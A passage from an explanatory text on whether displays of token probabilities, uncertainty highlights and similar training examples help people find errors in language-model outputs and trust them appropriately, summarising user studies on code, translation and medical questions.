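In a long reply, the test result also depends on whether we keep the text the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that this text is an input to the next token, so it can correctly get most of the credit for that token even when the user wants to know about the prompt. In the earlier example about the British head of state, Queen Elizabeth's name may remain almost certain if we change the prompt but keep the sentence about the year. If we make the same change and let the model write the whole reply again, it may give a different year and name.

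## Do people judge outputs better when shown these quantities?

Rerunning a model on altered prompts takes time, so most people checking an answer need something they can see at a glance. Several tools display token probabilities or similar texts next to the output. These displays could help people find errors, know when to trust the system, or understand why it gave a certain answer. Studies with participants have measured the first two outcomes, and colouring text by token probability has not reliably improved either.

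### What the displays show

The most common display colours each token by its probability. *LLMbench* (2026) does this for two responses side by side, and can also draw entropy as a landscape with peaks where the model was least certain. Other tools show what else the model might have written. In *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for generated code, users can select a token, see the alternatives, and make the model continue from one of them. *generAItor* (Spinner et al., 2024) arranges the alternatives as a tree. The linguists who tried it liked the tree, but this doesn't show that it helped them judge the outputs.

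Some displays also use embeddings. *Beyond One Output* (2026) combines many responses to one prompt into a graph and uses embedding similarity to decide which words to merge. Since opposites often have similar embeddings, the graph could merge "big" with "small". Another kind of display uses embeddings to find training examples that resemble the user's question and the model's answer.

### Finding errors in code

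In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct three short programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written with mistakes. Each programmer worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens whose probability was below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably need to change. To choose the last set of tokens, the researchers first had other programmers correct the same programs, then highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six had edited. Both kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of text.

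| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The low-probability highlights had no clear benefit on any measure. Programmers mostly ignored them, keeping 73.9% of the marked tokens, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. With the edit-based highlights, they kept 35.3% of the marked tokens, compared with 53.5% of the same tokens without highlighting.

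The highlighted tokens explain much of this. In a program that converts numbers to base 7, the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the edit-based highlights marked only the mistake, an extra "0". In another program, the probability highlights missed "end", which isn't a Python keyword. The model had in effect written Ruby instead of Python, and "end" is probably a very likely token after several lines of Ruby.

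The edit-based highlights had an unfair advantage because the researchers built them from corrections to the same programs used in the test. A practical tool would have to predict edits to new code. The study is therefore stronger evidence that probability highlights don't help than that a practical edit-based tool would help.

### Finding errors in translations

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, ran a larger study with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom took part in the main experiment. They corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as wrong numbers and missing negations, and assigned six translators to each of four displays:

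| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Uncertainty of the translation model | 100% | 60% |
| A model trained to detect errors | 62% | 60% |
| Edits by other translators | 65% | 63% |

Translators corrected more of the planted errors with highlights of any kind than without them. This is the best evidence that highlighting uncertain words can help people find errors. But each display had six translators, so one or two unusually careful people could account for much of the difference. The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error, yet translators left 40% of them uncorrected. Overall translation quality differed little between the displays, and no display made translators consistently faster. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

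The uncertainty highlights showed how much each token's log-probability varied when the researchers ran the translation model ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network. In a preliminary test, this variation was a much better predictor than log-probability of which words other translators would edit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with about 0.1 for log-probability. The benefit in the table therefore doesn't show that colouring words by their probability would help.

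A likely reason for the difference is that two good synonyms can stay evenly matched in all ten runs, so each has a low but stable probability. Small disturbances may affect a word more when the model has little basis for choosing it. There was a similar contrast in the experiments with noisy embeddings, between the harmless "At" and the mistaken "left" in a puzzle about footballers.

### Why a low probability may not mean an error

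A token's probability is low whenever several other tokens would fit equally well. A new variable could have any of a dozen sensible names, so each name gets a small share of the probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that programmers may mistake a low probability for a sign of error. In their study, the probability highlights often marked new variable names and the starts of new sections of code, where many continuations would work.

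Ordinary prose has the same problem. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that the most frequent low-probability tokens in written reasoning were either nearly interchangeable openings, such as "Okay" and "Alright", or words that express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". If a display colours both kinds the same shade of red, readers can't tell from the colour whether a token reflects a choice of style or a possible problem.

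*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) measured how badly this affects error detection, though without human participants. The study used translations by two open models in which annotators had already marked the errors, and flagged tokens whose probability was below a threshold. The average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, was 0.12 for both models. A method would score 0.12 if both shares were 12%. Random flagging scored 0.04 and 0.06, so the probabilities carried some information, but a translator who followed them would waste a lot of time. Asking the models to rate each word's correctness worked about as well, and the ratings hardly correlated with the probabilities.

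### Do people trust the right answers?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before giving their own answer. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

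- a single confidence score that the model had stated for the whole response
- a diagram of the argument, with the model's stated uncertainty for each step
- the response with each word in a darker red the lower its probability, and a slider to hide the less uncertain words.

The coloured words made participants agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made participants less confident in their own answers, and participants who saw the argument diagram also did less checking themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. More agreement isn't a sign of better judgement here, because half of the model's answers were wrong, and people who agree more often with right and wrong answers alike will get about as many questions right as before.

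One possible explanation is that a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. The experiment can't isolate the effect of colouring individual words, because the displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew uncertainty.

The calculation also made some words look more certain than they should. For a word made of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.2 and the other two have 0.99, because the first token nearly determines the rest of the word. The display shows an uncertainty of 42%, but a one-token word with a probability of 0.2 gets 80%. Zhou and colleagues found that later tokens in a word usually have higher certainty, so averaging tends to make long words look more certain. Drug names and diagnoses, which patients most need to check, often have several tokens.

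Missing highlights can also mislead people. Several programmers in the code study took a lack of highlights to mean that the code was correct, including one who said of unmarked text, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine". Highlights also can't mark missing code. Unmarked text may also have misled people in the translation study, where the trained error detector failed to mark an addition planted in the text. Only three of the six translators who used the detector corrected the addition, compared with all six who worked without highlights. These groups are too small to show that the missing highlight was the reason. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that the risk of trusting unmarked text is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample and so looks certain of it.

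### Showing similar training examples

Martens (2025), in *Find By Idea*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University, tested a display based on embeddings instead of probabilities. It's a small student study with 20 participants, who were mostly young. Fourteen of them used language models at least three times a week. Martens trained a small Llama 3.2 model further on 32 questions and answers about the Academy Awards, NASA and Nobel Prizes. When a participant asked a question, the display worked as follows:

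1. Average the embedding vectors of the question and the model's answer to get one vector for the conversation.
2. Compare it with the vector of each training example by cosine similarity.
3. Show the three most similar examples on a podium, with their sources and similarity percentages.

Participants put six questions to the model with the display and six without it, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5. In each set, one question had two conflicting answers in the training data, and the model always gave the wrong one. These are the average ratings, after some exclusions:

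| | Right answers | Wrong answers from conflicting data |
|---|---|---|
| Without similar examples | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| With similar examples | 4.75 | 3.06 |

The display helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, almost entirely by raising their trust in the right ones. Their trust in the wrong answers varied widely, but the average barely fell. Many who noticed the conflict gave a 1 or a 3, while others missed it and still trusted the answer. Some looked only at the top example, which could contain the same false answer as the model. Two examples with the same question and opposite answers can have almost the same vector, so cosine similarity is a poor way to tell which is right.

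The test was also unusually favorable to the display, because the 32 examples contained the answers to the questions, so participants could check an answer much as they would with a search engine. A commercial model's training data is usually secret and far too large to search this way, and the closest example might only share a topic with the question.

Martens says the examples don't make it any clearer why the model produced a certain output. A similar example may have had no influence on the answer, which may depend on examples that don't look similar. Showing influence would require an intervention, such as retraining the model without an example and seeing whether the answer changes.

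### Who measured what

| Study | Finding errors | Trusting to the right degree | Understanding the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Tests passed and tokens edited | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sarti and colleagues | Planted errors corrected, translation quality | Not measured | Not measured |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Correct answers | Agreement, confidence and outside checks | Not measured |
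| Martens | Not measured | Trust in right and wrong answers | Not measured |

Some programmers asked why the model was uncertain, but highlights don't show the reason. A study could test whether people understand the cause by asking them to predict the model's output after a word in the prompt changes. The closest test so far is of contrastive explanations, in which students guessed which of two words GPT-2 gave the higher probability. But those explanations contained information that neither a probability nor a list of similar texts provides.

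### What labels would a display need?

Readers may take a percentage next to a word as the chance that the statement is true, so the label has to make clear what is being measured, for example "chance of choosing this word here". A more useful display would also separate alternative wordings from alternative answers. In the elephant example, where grouping synonyms lowered the entropy, "big" had a probability of 0.40 and would count as uncertain under the threshold in the code study. The label could read "this word 40%, same meaning 90%, opposite meaning 10%". A person or another model would have to judge which alternatives mean the same in context.

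The mistakes people made show the need for two other labels. Unmarked text needs a note that nobody has checked it. Similar examples need a note that the percentage measures how similar the texts are, not the model's confidence, and that the example may not have influenced the answer.

None of the four studies tested labels like these, and more text can distract readers. Programmers in the code study found exact numbers distracting and strongly preferred simple shading. Explanations may also fail to correct the misreading, since some of Martens's participants kept treating the similarity percentage as the model's confidence even after he had explained what it meant.
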